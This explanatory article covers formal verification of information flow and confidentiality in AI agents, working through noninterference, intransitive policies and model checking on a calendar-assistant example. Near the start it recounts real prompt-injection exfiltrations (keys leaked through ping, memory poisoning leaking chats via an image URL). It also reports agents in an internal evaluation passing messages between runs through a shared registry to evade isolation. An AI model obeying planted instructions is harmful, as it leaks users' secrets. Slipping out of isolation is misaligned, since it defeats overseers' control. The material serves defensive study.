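# Formal verification of information flow and confidentiality in AI agents

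## What does it mean for an AI agent to keep information confidential?

Formal verification uses mathematical proof, usually with a computer checking each step, to establish that a system has a precisely stated property. Information-flow security is the branch of computer security that deals with where information goes after a program has read it. Both are relevant to AI agents because an agent that reads private data and also sends messages, opens web pages or writes files may leak that data, by mistake or because an attacker has misled it. A proof in this field aims to show that private data does not influence what outsiders see, or influences it only through an approved step.

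Most of the theory predates agents that run on language models. Denning's *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* (1976) describes mathematically which information flows a system permits. Goguen and Meseguer's *Security Policies and Security Models* (1982) defines noninterference, the subject's central property. Researchers have since applied both ideas to these agents.

### The agent loop and its edges

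An AI agent is a program in which a language model, or another learned policy, chooses actions step by step. The model only produces text. Ordinary code around it, called the harness, supplies its input, runs the tools it requests and applies any checks. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual loop. The harness starts with a list of messages containing the developer's instructions and the user's task. It sends the model this list and descriptions of the available tools. The model returns either a final answer or a request to call a tool with particular arguments. If it requests a tool, the harness runs the tool, appends the result to the list and queries the model again. The harness can block a requested call, so it is the natural place for a check. Many agents also have a memory that outlasts a single task, such as saved notes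 or preferences.

Suppose an assistant has access to one person's calendar and email, and an outside contact writes to ask for a meeting on Thursday afternoon. The assistant checks the calendar, finds that the slot is taken by a job interview the person has told nobody about, and replies. This private fact enters the message list through the calendar tool's result, stays there, and may also be saved to memory, but the contact sees only the reply.

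Costa and colleagues assume an adversary of roughly this kind, who cannot read the model's inputs and outputs but can tamper with data that tools fetch from untrusted places and can observe the effects of some tool calls. Those effects are easy to overlook, since even a web search may show up in the visited site's traffic statistics. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper from researchers at Google, NVIDIA and several universities, collects eleven real attacks, some of which leaked data through very unusual channels. In one, an instruction hidden in a code file led the coding agent Claude Code to read secret keys and then run `ping`, a network command that needed no human approval. The name lookup that `ping` performs carried the keys to the attacker's server. In another, text planted in ChatGPT's memory caused the macOS app to send later conversations to an attacker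 inside the web address of an invisible image. The same paper describes an incident in which OpenAI's agents, during internal evaluations, used a shared software registry to pass messages between runs that OpenAI had meant to isolate.

A claim of confidentiality must therefore list what the outsider can observe. In their survey *Language-Based Information-Flow Security*, Sabelfeld and Myers (2003) explain that a system protects information only relative to a model of what the attacker can observe, which may include timing, power consumption or whether a program ever stops. A proof about the assistant's outgoing email does not rule out leaks through its name lookups.

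### Secrecy, trust and labels

Confidentiality keeps information from reaching the wrong destinations, while the related property of integrity keeps information from the wrong sources out of places where it could do damage. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) associates confidentiality with the question of who may observe the data, and integrity with the question of what sources influenced it. The answers vary independently. A calendar entry the owner wrote is secret and trusted, while a random web page is public and untrusted.

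A label marks a piece of data as secret or public, and as trusted or untrusted. Labels are ordered by where data may flow. Public data may flow to a place for secrets, and trusted data may flow to a place for untrusted data, but secret data may not flow to a public place, nor untrusted data to a trusted one. Reading each label as a set of warnings explains why "untrusted" sits above "trusted" in this order, just as "secret" sits above "public". *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) represents labels this way, as subsets of the two marks "untrusted" and "secret". Data may flow from one label to another when the destination's label includes every warning in the data's label.

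| Label | Example | May flow to |
|---|---|---|
| trusted, public | the owner's request to "find a time on Thursday" | all four labels |
| trusted, secret | a calendar entry by the owner | itself; untrusted, secret |
| untrusted, public | a web page | itself; untrusted, secret |
| untrusted, secret | a summary of that entry and that page together | itself only |

The last row follows from a rule for combining data. In Denning's model, a value computed from several others gets the lowest label that all of their labels may flow to, which Denning calls the join. Here the join combines the inputs' warnings. The same rule applies to richer labels. Costa and colleagues give the example of one document that users A, B and C may read and another that B, C and D may read. Only B and C may read a text that draws on both. The rule is imprecise for a language model because nobody can reliably tell which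 part of the input shaped the output. *SPA* (2026) reviews agent systems, including one design that gives the model's whole context the combined label of everything the model has received. Carrying labels along in this way during a run is called taint tracking.

Denning also required the order to be transitive, so if information may flow from A to B and from B to C, it may also flow from A to C. Otherwise a program could get around a ban on copying from A to C by copying through B. Policies that let secrets out only through an approved step must drop this requirement.

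An attacker can use prompt injection to make an agent leak secrets. The attacker places instructions in text that the agent will read, and the model follows them as if they came from the user. Costa and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to summarise recent emails about a project and send the summary to a manager. One of the emails contains an instruction to forward the top message in the mailbox to the attacker. Untrusted text has chosen the action, which is a failure of integrity, and the action then sends out a secret, which is a failure of confidentiality. The calendar assistant is also vulnerable, since anyone who can send an invitation can put text into a calendar.

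Costa and colleagues propose an integrity rule and a confidentiality rule. The integrity rule allows a consequential tool call only if trusted data alone led to it. The confidentiality rule allows a call to send data only if every recipient is allowed to read it. With the confidentiality rule alone, an attacker can still steer the agent, but cannot make it send a secret to someone who isn't allowed to read it. With the integrity rule alone, the agent can still send secrets to such people, but only when trusted inputs led it to do so, so Costa and colleagues treat the release as intentional. That assumption is weaker for a language model than for ordinary software because, as they point out, models misread users and make needless tool calls even when all the data is trusted.

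### Noninterference

Labels and rules are supposed to secure a property called noninterference. Goguen and Meseguer defined it for groups of users. One group does not interfere with another if what the first group does, using certain commands, has no effect on what the second group can see. They modeled the system as an abstract machine with a set of states, a function that gives the next state for each user's command, and a function that gives what each user sees in each state. The test for interference deletes the first group's commands from a sequence and compares what the second group sees with and without them. The machine satisfies noninterference if the two views agree for every sequence. Goguen and Meseguer kept the policy (who must not affect whom) separate from the description of the machine, so that one can state the policy first and then check whether a given machine satisfies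 it.

Later work more often varies a secret input than deletes commands. Sabelfeld and Myers state the condition over two runs: if two starting states agree on everything public, an attacker must be unable to tell the resulting behaviours apart. For a program without randomness, write view(h, p) for everything an outsider observes when the program runs with secret input h and public input p. Noninterference is then

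view(h, p) = view(h′, p), for all secrets h and h′ and every public input p.

Suppose the calendar assistant receives the same email from the contact in two runs. The Thursday slot is busy in both, with the interview in one and a dentist's appointment in the other. If the contact gets the same reply in both runs, and this holds for every such pair of entries and every incoming email, the replies reveal nothing about why the slot is busy. This policy treats the fact that the slot is busy as public. An owner who wanted to hide that too would need a stricter policy, and the assistant could hardly do its job under it without approval to release some information.

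The formula also catches leaks in which nobody copies the secret. Denning gives the example of a program that sets b to 0 if a is 0 and otherwise leaves b alone. If b starts at 1, its final value reveals whether a was 0, even when the program skips the assignment. This is an implicit flow. An assistant leaks in the same way if it answers promptly when the entry is a dentist's appointment but stays silent when it is an interview.

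Integrity can be defined the same way, with untrusted inputs in place of secret ones and trusted results in place of what an outsider sees. *Formalization of Security* (Barthe, 2026) accordingly treats the basic confidentiality and integrity policies as two instances of noninterference. Because a language model can give different replies to the same input, Garby and colleagues compare probability distributions over outcomes. Their version of noninterference also lets a secret influence whether the run finishes, a standard concession in the field.

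### Why permissions do not give it

Access control determines who may open a file or call a tool, but not what a program does with the contents afterwards. Sabelfeld and Myers note that protecting a secret by permissions alone would require granting access only to programs that will not leak it, and identifying those programs is itself the information-flow problem. The calendar assistant must read the calendar to do its work, so a permission check rightly allows it, but the check does not determine whether the assistant's reply will leak what it read.

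In *Hyperproperties*, Clarkson and Schneider (2009) distinguish requirements by the kind of evidence that reveals a violation. A trace is the sequence of states in one run. Many requirements are sets of acceptable traces, and a system satisfies such a requirement if all its traces belong to the set. Access control is one example, because every operation in a single run can be checked against the requester's rights. Another is the rule that a system must not write to the network after reading a file.

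Noninterference can't be checked by looking at a single run. Suppose the assistant replied "Thursday doesn't work, how about Friday?" Whether that reply leaks anything about the entry depends on what the assistant would have written had the entry been the dentist. Clarkson and Schneider call a requirement on the whole set of a system's traces a hyperproperty. A hyperproperty is k-safety if every violation can be shown with at most k finite runs. Ordinary safety is the case k = 1, where a single finite run shows a violation that no continuation can undo. Noninterference in the two-run form above is 2-safety, and *Property Directed Self Composition* (2019) uses it as the example of the class. Two finite runs with the same public inputs and different views are enough to refute it.

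The number k matters for verification because Clarkson and Schneider prove that any k-safety requirement on a system is equivalent to an ordinary safety requirement on k copies of it running side by side. Tools for checking ordinary safety can then check k-safety.

Some versions of noninterference for probabilistic or nondeterministic systems are not 2-safety properties, because they require only that the set of possible public outputs be the same whatever the secret. Clarkson and Schneider describe a system that outputs 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit, with no rule about which. It satisfies this requirement because its possible outputs are 0 and 1 whatever the secret bit is. But a system that always outputs the secret bit is a valid implementation of it, and that system leaks the secret every time. If a system satisfies a safety hyperproperty, such as a 2-safety property, it still satisfies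 it after a designer removes some of its possible behaviours. This stronger form is the one worth having for agents, because their choices shift with the model and the prompt.

### Testing, monitoring and proof

Testing runs the agent on chosen cases and records what happens. Garby and colleagues tested their agent on the banking tasks in AgentDojo, a benchmark of prompt-injection attacks, and the attacks failed in all but two of 1,296 runs. That is good evidence about those attacks, but weaker evidence about a new attack by someone who has studied the defence. Testing for confidentiality is also harder because a single run with an innocent-looking output is no evidence of a leak or of safety unless the tester repeats it with a different secret.

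A monitor watches the agent while it runs and can block its actions. It works against attacks that nobody anticipated, as long as every action passes through it. In the OpenAI incident, the restrictions covered the agents' direct connections but not requests the registry made on their behalf. A monitor also observes only the current run, whereas noninterference is defined by comparing two runs.

A proof covers every run of a system, but it applies to a mathematical description of that system. Garby and colleagues prove their theorem for every program in a small language for writing agents, and the proof assistant Lean has checked the proof. The program that executes the language is itself the harness. The model is outside the proof, which allows it to produce any text at all. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* takes the same position, that security should rely on the checks around the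 model and assume nothing about the model itself.

Goguen and Meseguer divided the work of proving a system secure into four stages: find out what security a community needs, express it as a formal requirement, model the system, and verify that the model meets the requirement. Only the last stage is purely mathematical. A correct proof can still rest on a policy that omits a secret or a model that omits a channel, and someone must separately show that the running code matches the model.

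### The calendar machine

A state machine in the style of Goguen and Meseguer can model the calendar assistant with three bits. The secret bit s is 1 if the busy slot is a confidential interview and 0 otherwise, and it stays fixed during a run. The bits m and o represent the assistant's memory and outbox, and both start at 0. At each step the model picks one of three actions, and it can repeat them in any order. READ looks up the calendar, SEND emails the outside contact, and THINK produces text without using either tool.

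The guarded version adds a flag t, which also starts at 0.

| Action | Plain version | Guarded version |
|---|---|---|
| READ | sets m to s | sets m to s and t to 1 |
| SEND | sets o to m | sets o to m if t is 0; does nothing if t is 1 |
| THINK | changes nothing | changes nothing |

The flag t is a one-bit label on the memory, and the guard on SEND is a simplified form of the rule against writing to the network after reading a file. No action sets t back to 0, so neither version has an approved way to release anything.

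The outside contact sees o after every step and never sees s, m or t. Let o(s, w) be the value of the outbox after the machine has carried out the finite sequence of actions w with secret s. Noninterference for the machine is the requirement that

o(0, w) = o(1, w), for every finite sequence w of READ, SEND and THINK.

The actions w serve as the public input, so they are the same in both runs. The comparison therefore does not cover a model that reads the calendar and chooses different actions depending on what it finds.

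## How can a policy let information out only through an approved step?

The guarded calendar machine keeps the interview secret by never sending anything after it has read the calendar, so it can't answer the contact's question about Thursday, which is what the assistant is for. The owner would rather let calendar information out only through one step that someone has checked.

Three domains are enough to express such a policy. H is the private calendar, D is the release step (the downgrader) and L is the outside contact. The policy permits the flows H → D and D → L but not H → L. Under Denning's transitive order, permitting the first two would also permit the third, so the policy has to be intransitive.

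The need for such policies is older than AI agents. *Complexity and Unwinding for Intransitive Noninterference* (Eggert, Schnoor and colleagues, 2018) mentions distributing battle plans, replying to freedom-of-information requests and sending encrypted text over an insecure network. *Noninterference, Transitivity, and Channel-Control Security Policies* (Rushby, 1992) describes an encryption controller that receives plain-text messages on its Red side. The message bodies pass through an encryption component, Crypto, while the headers, which network switches must be able to read, pass through a component called Bypass. The Black side reassembles the messages and sends them out. Everything Black handles originates in Red, but it must come through Crypto or Bypass.

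A working assistant needs more arrows than these. For instance, it needs L → D so that the contact's request can reach the release step. The calculations below omit such arrows because they open no direct route from H to L.

### The purge test

Eggert and colleagues use a state machine like that of Goguen and Meseguer, with domains in place of users and a function dom that assigns each action to the domain that performs it. Below, obs(α, u) is what domain u observes after the machine carries out the action sequence α from the start. The policy is a relation between domains, drawn as arrows, and every domain has an arrow to itself because it can always affect itself.

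A version of the calendar machine with a release step needs two bits, b and o, which both start at 0. The bit b is 1 once Thursday is taken, and o is the outbox.

| Action | Domain | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| h: the owner enters a confidential interview on Thursday | H | sets b to 1 |
| d: the release step tells the contact whether Thursday is taken | D | sets o to b |
| l: the contact reads the reply | L | changes nothing |

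H and D observe b, and L observes o. The secret is now an event, the owner's action h, rather than an input that stays fixed throughout the run, so the test for a leak compares a run that contains h with one that lacks it.

Goguen and Meseguer's deletion test extends to any number of domains. The function purge(α, u) deletes from α every action whose domain has no arrow to u. A machine is P-secure, in the terminology of the later literature, if

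obs(α, u) = obs(purge(α, u), u), for every sequence α and every domain u.

In the run h, d, l, the owner enters the interview, the release step reports that Thursday is taken, and the contact reads the report. The policy was meant to permit this flow. But H has no arrow to L, so purge deletes h and leaves d, l. The contact observes 1 after h, d, l and 0 after d, l, so the machine fails the check.

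Rushby attributes the failure to an overly strong requirement. Under purge, if the policy has no arrow from H to L, L may not observe any effect of H's activity, even through D. Adding H → L would be too permissive, because H could then communicate with L without restriction. Rushby concludes that the policy makes sense under purge only if D consists of two isolated halves, one that receives from H and one that sends to L.

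*Unwinding Conditional Noninterference* (Zhang, 2010) uses a small machine to show that this goes a little too far. User u can flip a bit that v sees, and v can flip a bit that w sees. The machine passes the purge test for the policy u → v → w, but v can tell w something about u by looking at the first bit and then deciding whether to flip the second. The same thing happens in the calendar example if d is replaced with two actions, "reply that Thursday is taken" and "reply that Thursday is free", and a person chooses between them after looking at the calendar. The contact's view then depends only on which reply action occurred, so the machine passes. The information travels in the person's choice, which the machine does not represent. Leaving that choice out suits an owner who writes every reply personally, but not a program that copies from the calendar or a language model, whose choices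 might themselves leak information.

### Keeping what the release step has passed on

Rushby credits Haigh and Young with the first really satisfactory treatment of intransitive policies. They delete an action of H only if no action of D comes after it, so whether an action may affect L depends on the whole sequence of actions that follows it. Haigh and Young described the key function informally, and Rushby defined it formally under the name "sources".

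The set sources(α, u) contains u and every domain from which a chain of permitted steps within α leads to u. For the empty sequence it is {u}. For a sequence that begins with an action a and continues with α,

- sources(aα, u) = sources(α, u) ∪ {dom(a)}, if dom(a) has an arrow to some domain in sources(α, u);
- sources(aα, u) = sources(α, u), otherwise.

The intransitive purge, ipurge, leaves the empty sequence unchanged. For a sequence aα, it keeps the first action a if dom(a) is in sources(aα, u), deletes it otherwise, and then applies the same rule to α. Each set of sources depends on what comes later in the run, so a calculation by hand starts from the end. The table shows this calculation for the observer L.

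| Run | Part considered | Sources for L | Its first action |
|---|---|---|---|
| h, d, l | l | {L} | keep l |
| | d, l | {D, L} | keep d |
| | h, d, l | {H, D, L} | keep h |
| d, h, l | l | {L} | keep l |
| | h, l | {L} | delete h |
| | d, h, l | {D, L} | keep d |

In the first run, ipurge keeps h because D is already in the set when the calculation reaches h, and H has an arrow to D. The run therefore stays h, d, l. In the second run, no action of D follows h, so the set contains only L when the calculation reaches h. H has no arrow to L, so ipurge removes h and turns d, h, l into d, l.

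Haigh and Young's definition, now usually called IP-security, is the purge test with ipurge in place of purge. The calendar machine passes it because the outbox holds 1 exactly when some d has followed some h, and ipurge never deletes an h that a d follows.

An interview entered before the assistant's reply may therefore affect the reply. One entered afterwards must not change anything the contact can see until the release step runs again. Suppose instead that the calendar also updated a public availability page, so that h changed the contact's view directly. After h alone the contact would observe 1, but ipurge would reduce that run to the empty sequence, after which the contact observes 0, so the machine would correctly fail the definition. Rushby proves that ipurge and purge give the same result for a transitive policy, so the intransitive definition can serve as the general one.

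A language model that reads the calendar and chooses the next tool call also needs a place in the policy. If it has an arrow to L, it can release whatever it has read without going through the approved step. Giving the model its own domain M leads to the policy H → M → D → L, under which an entry can affect the contact only after M acts and then D acts. These definitions assume a deterministic machine, so the model's randomness needs further treatment. Eggert and van der Meyden (2018), in *Dynamic Intransitive Noninterference Revisited*, point out that an extra domain can often represent the source of the randomness, provided the policy includes that domain too. Engelhardt, van der Meyden and Zhang instead change the definitions, proposing several candidates in *Intransitive Noninterference in Nondeterministic Systems*.

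### Two secrets and their order

IP-security has a flaw, which van der Meyden (2008), in *On Notions of Causality and Distributed Knowledge*, demonstrates with two secret sources. H1 may pass information to D1, H2 to D2, and both D1 and D2 to L. No other arrows exist. Let two colleagues each have a private calendar and a release step, and let one contact receive notices from both. Compare these runs:

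- h1, h2, d1, d2
- h2, h1, d1, d2

For the observer L, ipurge keeps all four actions, in order, in both runs. A system can therefore show the contact which colleague made an entry first and still be IP-secure, for example with an inbox that sorts the two notices by the time of the underlying entries. Yet D1 has the same history in both runs, since it observes only h1 and its own action, and the same is true of D2. Such an inbox would show the contact an order that the two release steps, the only permitted sources of information, could not work out even by pooling everything they had observed.

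Van der Meyden's remedy is to define the most that each domain may know after a run, and to require that its observations depend on nothing more. The function ta builds this up one action at a time. For the empty sequence, ta(ε, u) = ε, where ε marks that nothing has happened. For a sequence α followed by an action a,

- ta(αa, u) = ta(α, u), if dom(a) has no arrow to u;
- ta(αa, u) = (ta(α, u), ta(α, dom(a)), a), otherwise.

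When a domain acts, each domain it may affect adds to its record the action and everything the acting domain was permitted to know just before it. A machine is TA-secure if, for every domain u, any two runs that give u the same record, called its ta value, also give u the same observation.

In both of the runs above, D1's value when it acts is (ε, ε, h1) and D2's is (ε, ε, h2). The contact's value after either run is therefore

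((ε, (ε, ε, h1), d1), (ε, ε, h2), d2).

It does not record whether h1 or h2 came first, so a TA-secure system must show the contact the same thing after both runs. The order of d1 and d2 correctly remains visible, because L may observe both.

Eggert and colleagues show that TA-security is exactly IP-security plus a rule about adjacent actions. Their order must stay hidden from u unless a domain that may observe both is u itself or acts at that point or later. So if an agent routes both calendars through the same release step D, TA-security lets D receive the order of their actions, and lets the contact learn it once D acts. An owner who wants to hide the order needs separate release steps, or a requirement on D that the policy does not express.

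Controlling which domains can read and write each storage location is enough to enforce TA-security. Rushby requires the policy to have an arrow from one domain to another whenever the first can write to a location that the second can read. Each action must also depend only on locations its domain may read and change only locations its domain may write. Under these conditions Rushby proves IP-security, and van der Meyden (2015) strengthens the conclusion to TA-security. The calendar machine meets the arrow requirement because H writes b, D reads b and writes o, and L reads only o. The sorted inbox violates it because the owners' actions write the times that determine what the contact reads. Permission to open the calendar is not enough to secure the replies, but permissions covering every location the components share do secure the route.

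### Has the release step seen what it releases?

TA-security lets a domain pass on information that it is allowed to have but has never observed. Van der Meyden's example is someone forwarding an email attachment without opening it. If D is a person who approves outgoing messages, a system can satisfy TA-security even if D approves messages without reading them.

TO-security closes this gap by replacing what the acting domain may know with what it has observed. A domain's view is the sequence of its own actions and observations, with consecutive repeats of an observation merged because the domain has no clock to tell how long each lasted. For a domain u, the function *to* starts from u's first observation and is built like *ta*, except that an action a adds the acting domain's view just before a. ITO-security is slightly more permissive. When another domain's action affects u, it adds that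 domain's view just after the action, so the release step may also pass on what it first observes as a result of releasing.

The calendar machine separates these definitions if D's screen varies while the rest of the machine stays the same.

| What D observes | TO | ITO | TA |
|---|---|---|---|
| whether Thursday is taken, as soon as the owner enters the interview | secure | secure | secure |
| the answer, but only once it has gone out | not secure | secure | secure |
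| nothing, at any time | not secure | not secure | secure |

The middle row corresponds to a machine that van der Meyden works through by hand in *Architectural Refinement and Notions of Intransitive Noninterference* (2012). Just before d, D has observed only 0 in both the run d and the run h, d, so the two runs have the same *to* value for L. But L then observes 0 in one and 1 in the other, which breaks TO-security. Just after d, D's view is 0, d, 0 in one run and 0, d, 1 in the other. The *ito* values therefore differ, so ITO-security permits L's observations to differ.

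An approval step that shows the message before the button is pressed fits the first row, and one that shows it only afterwards, in the "sent" folder, fits the second. Removing information from D's screen can make a TO-secure system insecure. Van der Meyden explains that this happens because TO- and ITO-security set a lower bound as well as an upper bound on what domains observe. P-, IP- and TA-security set no lower bound, so a system that is secure under one of them stays secure when its domains observe less.

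Each definition implies the next in the order P, TO, ITO, TA, IP. The reverse implications do not hold in general, but all five definitions are equivalent for transitive policies. TA-security is the sensible default for an agent. It rules out the leak through ordering, permissions on storage can enforce it, and an efficient algorithm can check whether a finite machine satisfies it. No algorithm can do this in general for TO- or ITO-security, but they are worth the extra effort where a person approves releases, because approval gives no protection if the person has not read what they are approving.

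A designer can also start with three domains and divide them later. Van der Meyden (2012) proves that a system secure for a finer policy is also secure for the coarse one, under any of the five definitions, as long as the finer policy adds no arrow between parts of two domains that had none between them. For example, the designer could split the owner's side into a calendar, a mailbox and a notes file without a new proof of the overall policy.

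### When permissions change during a run

So far the arrows have been fixed, but an agent's permissions often change during a task, as when the owner grants access to the calendar and later withdraws it. Goguen and Meseguer's full 1982 model allows for this. It includes a table of who may do what, commands that update the table, and policies that can depend on its current contents. Zhang develops their idea of attaching a condition to each prohibition. The condition can depend on what happened before an action, such as whether one user gave another write access to a file and later revoked it. It can also depend on what happens afterwards, such as whether a secret message is encrypted before it is sent. The ipurge test is a condition of this second kind.

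When a policy can change, whether a flow is currently permitted can itself reveal information. *Noninterference with Local Policies* (Eggert, Schnoor and Wilke, 2012) attaches a separate policy to each state, so that a user could, for example, separate a web browser from an instant messenger while banking but not while reading the news. One machine in the paper has an administrator A and two users, H and L. At the start, H may affect L, and H's action changes L's observation from 0 to 1. After A performs an action a, H may no longer affect L, and H's action changes nothing. A may never affect anyone. Each half of the machine obeys its own policy, but the machine as a whole leaks information, because L can conclude from observing 1 that A has not acted. The paper calls the permission from H to L "useless" because no system can use it without revealing something about A.

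The deletion test detects this leak only if, after deleting a from the run a, h, it continues from the state before a, where H is still allowed to affect L. The test then keeps h, so the runs a, h and h must look alike to L. An earlier definition by Leslie continued from the state after a, where L is not allowed to observe h, and so deleted both actions. It never compared the two runs, so the machine counted as secure.

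Eggert and van der Meyden examine the opposite case, in which an action opens an arrow. P is an authority whose action p permits A to affect B, and P itself never has an arrow to anyone. After p, A's action a changes what B observes, so B learns that p must have occurred. Whether this violates the policy depends on how the policy is read. The permissive reading allows it because the arrow from A to B was in force when A acted. On the prohibitive reading, B should have learned nothing about P, since no path ever led from P to B. They define a version of TA-security for each reading. The permissive version applies whichever arrows are in force at each action. The prohibitive version lets information pass only if the sender and receiver could tell that the arrow is in force by combining what they are permitted to know. Here A and B are not permitted to know about p, so no information may pass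 from A to B.

In the calendar, P is the owner granting permission, A is the release step and B is the contact. A reply reveals to the contact that the owner has granted permission. An arrow from P to A removes the conflict, because information about the permission may then flow to the release step and on to the contact. A harness can usually provide this arrow by keeping the permission table where the release step consults it. If the timing of a grant is sensitive, the owner should be wary of any reply that only a new permission makes possible. Eggert and van der Meyden also identify a general condition, locality, on the information domains have about the policy, and prove that the two readings agree exactly when it holds.

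### What the policy leaves open

Even with fixed permissions and the strictest suitable definition, the policy H → D → L restricts only the route that information takes. If the release step copied the whole calendar entry into the reply, including the interviewer's name and the employer's address, the machine would still be IP-, TA- and TO-secure, provided D had observed the entry first. A single approved answer about Thursday may also carry everything the owner has entered up to then, because for the observer L, ipurge keeps every action of H that comes before an action of D. If the policy also includes L → D, the wording of the contact's request may influence what D sends.

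Rushby acknowledges the limit in a footnote about Crypto and Bypass: "It is a separate problem to specify what those components must do." A Bypass that passed entire messages along as if they were headers would still comply with every arrow in the diagram. Eggert and colleagues therefore describe a two-part argument for the encryption controller. The arrows constrain the large, untrusted components, and each small, trusted component has a local rule. Crypto must encrypt all its output, and Bypass must check the structure and content of headers. Goguen and Meseguer had likewise thought it needlessly dangerous to admit trusted subsystems that may do anything at all, and wanted a precise policy for how each one interacts with the rest of the system.

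For the calendar, the local rule could be that the reply depends on the Thursday entry only through whether the slot is taken. This is ordinary noninterference applied to D alone. Proving it requires examining D's code, which the arrows do not describe.

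## Why can an agent's states not all be checked?

The calendar machine is small enough for a computer to check every state it can reach, a method called explicit-state model checking. The checker starts from the initial state, carries out every possible action, stores each new state and continues from there until it finds no more. In each state it tests an invariant, a condition that must always hold. If the invariant fails, the checker returns the sequence of actions that led to the failure. *AgentRFC* (2026), a study of communication protocols for agents, uses a checker of this kind called TLC, which reads models written in the specification language TLA+. TLC explores a finite version of each model, for instance one with a fixed number of messages. A search that runs out of new states covers runs of every length, because a longer run can only revisit states already tested.

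An invariant describes one state of one run, but noninterference compares two runs. Self-composition lets an invariant cover both runs by treating two copies of the machine, run side by side, as a single larger machine. The copies get different secrets and the same public inputs, and the invariant requires the outsider to see the same thing in both. The table shows every pair of states that the plain calendar machine can reach when both copies take the same actions.

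| Actions so far | Copy with s = 0 | Copy with s = 1 | Does the contact see the same? |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | m = 0, o = 0 | m = 0, o = 0 | yes |
| READ | m = 0, o = 0 | m = 1, o = 0 | yes |
| READ, SEND | m = 0, o = 0 | m = 1, o = 1 | no |

The leak appears in the third pair. The guarded version reaches only two pairs, the initial one and the one after READ, and the outboxes match in both. Checking these two pairs therefore proves noninterference for every sequence of actions.

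Self-composition can square the number of states to check, because if one copy has n states, the pair may have n². The order in which the copies take their steps also affects how hard the proof is. *Property Directed Self Composition* gives the example of a program that inserts a secret number into an array. One loop looks for the right position, so its length depends on the secret, and a second loop adds steps so that the total is always the same. If the copies move in lockstep, one leaves the first loop before the other, and the proof has to describe how far apart they are. The paper's algorithm chooses the schedule during verification and can let one copy wait for the other. Two runs of an agent fall out of step in the same way if one makes an extra tool call.

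### The cost of an exact answer

For some definitions of security, a checker can avoid listing pairs of states. Eggert and colleagues group together states that an observer must not be able to tell apart. To check P-security, their algorithm first merges the groups of any two states connected by an action that the policy hides from the observer. Whenever two states are in the same group, it merges the groups of the states that each action leads to from those two. If two states that look different to the observer end up in the same group, the machine is insecure.

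On the calendar machine with a release step, the contact is not allowed to learn of the owner's action h, so the algorithm merges the states before and after h. The action d leads from one of these states to an empty outbox and from the other to a full one. The contact can tell the two outboxes apart, so the machine fails, and the algorithm returns two runs as evidence, d alone and h followed by d. The algorithm for IP-security does not carry a merge through the actions of domains that are allowed to learn about the hidden action, so it stops at d and the machine passes. For TA-security, a further stage merges the states reached by doing two unrelated actions in either order.

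For a machine with n states, a actions and d domains, the running times are as follows, up to an effectively constant factor.

| Definition | Time to check a finite machine |
|---|---|
| P-security | d × a × n |
| IP-security | d² × a × n |
| TA-security | d³ × a × n |
| TO-security, ITO-security | no algorithm exists |

The time grows in proportion to the number of states, n, rather than n², because n states can merge at most n − 1 times. An earlier procedure for IP-security by Hadj-Alouane and colleagues could take time exponential in the number of states.

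No algorithm can decide for every machine whether it is TO-secure or ITO-secure, even under one fixed policy with four domains. Eggert and colleagues prove this for TO-security using the Post correspondence problem, the problem of deciding whether some sequence of positions produces the same text from two lists of words. For example, the lists "ab", "c" and "a", "bc" have a match because the first word followed by the second gives "abc" in both. No algorithm can decide whether a match exists for every two lists. For any two lists, Eggert and colleagues construct a machine in which one domain spells out a text, another picks a list and names positions in it, and a third sees the positions and ends the run. The fourth then learns which list was used. If a match exists, the domains that may inform the fourth see exactly the same things whichever list is used, so the fourth's observation breaks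 TO-security. If no match exists, the machine is secure. An algorithm that decided TO-security would therefore also decide whether any two lists have a match.

The number of states is finite, but TO-security compares everything a domain has seen so far, and that record can grow without limit. It can still be possible to prove whether an individual machine is TO-secure. A machine that passes the P-security check is also TO-secure, and one that fails the TA-security check is not. The calendar machine with a release step fails the P-security check but passes the TA-security check, so its TO-security needs a separate argument.

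### Counting the states of an agent

A running time proportional to the number of states sounds cheap, but an agent has too many states. The state of a running agent includes its context, the text that the model receives at each step. Models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. If the context has room for 100,000 tokens and the vocabulary contains 100,000 different ones, the number of possible contexts is

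100,000^100,000 = 10^500,000.

Self-composition squares the number of states to 10^1,000,000. A computer that checked a billion states per second for a billion years would check fewer than 10^26. Memory is also an obstacle, because the algorithms above store an entry for every state.

Many of those contexts will never occur, but many others could, because outsiders write part of the context. A 100-token email has 10^500 possible values, and an attacker may send any of them. The general cause is that the number of states grows exponentially with the number of variables, as Eggert and colleagues point out. They suggest using formulas to represent large sets of states, the idea behind solver-based search, but call this approach's performance unpredictable. Formulas for the harness can be short, but an exact formula for the model would have to describe the whole neural network.

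### A model that may return anything

The usual approach is to describe only the harness in detail. The description allows any output wherever the harness would call the language model, and it replaces the context with a few facts that the harness acts on, such as the flag t. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 38 studies, describes one such system, AgentVerify, which treats the model as an oracle inside a machine with finitely many states. An oracle is a component whose answers the analysis does not try to predict. The calendar machine also leaves the model's choices open, by allowing READ, SEND and THINK in any order.

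This is sound for rules about single runs because the description includes every run a real model could produce. If no run in the description breaks the rule, no real run does either. The result still holds if the developer switches to another model or an attacker takes control of the model's output, but it depends on an accurate description of the harness and on every tool call passing through that harness.

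Almost any useful agent fails noninterference if the model may return different outputs in the two copies from the very start, because the replies may differ by chance. *Model checking of hyperproperties for high-level relational models* (2025) discusses a weaker property, generalized noninterference, which allows for such differences. It requires that for any two runs there is a third with the public part of the first and the secret part of the second. If the model may write anything, this third run always exists, so the agent passes even though the real model may copy the calendar entry into every reply. Clarkson and Schneider's system that outputs 0, 1 or the secret bit passes for the same reason.

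A sound version requires the two copies of the model to return the same output until they have received different text, after which their outputs may differ. This amounts to proving noninterference for every possible function from contexts to outputs. It also covers a model that picks its words at random, if the random draws count as public input and are the same in both copies.

The guarded calendar machine passes this stricter test. Both copies act alike until the first READ, after which t blocks SEND in both, so the model's later choices cannot reach the contact. Unlike the comparison with identical actions, this test covers a model that reads the calendar and acts on what it finds. Suppose the harness also offered an action ACK that sends a fixed message, "I'll get back to you", with no guard because the text contains nothing private. The machine would still pass the comparison with identical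 actions, but it would fail the stricter test, because a model could choose to send the message if the entry is an interview and not otherwise.

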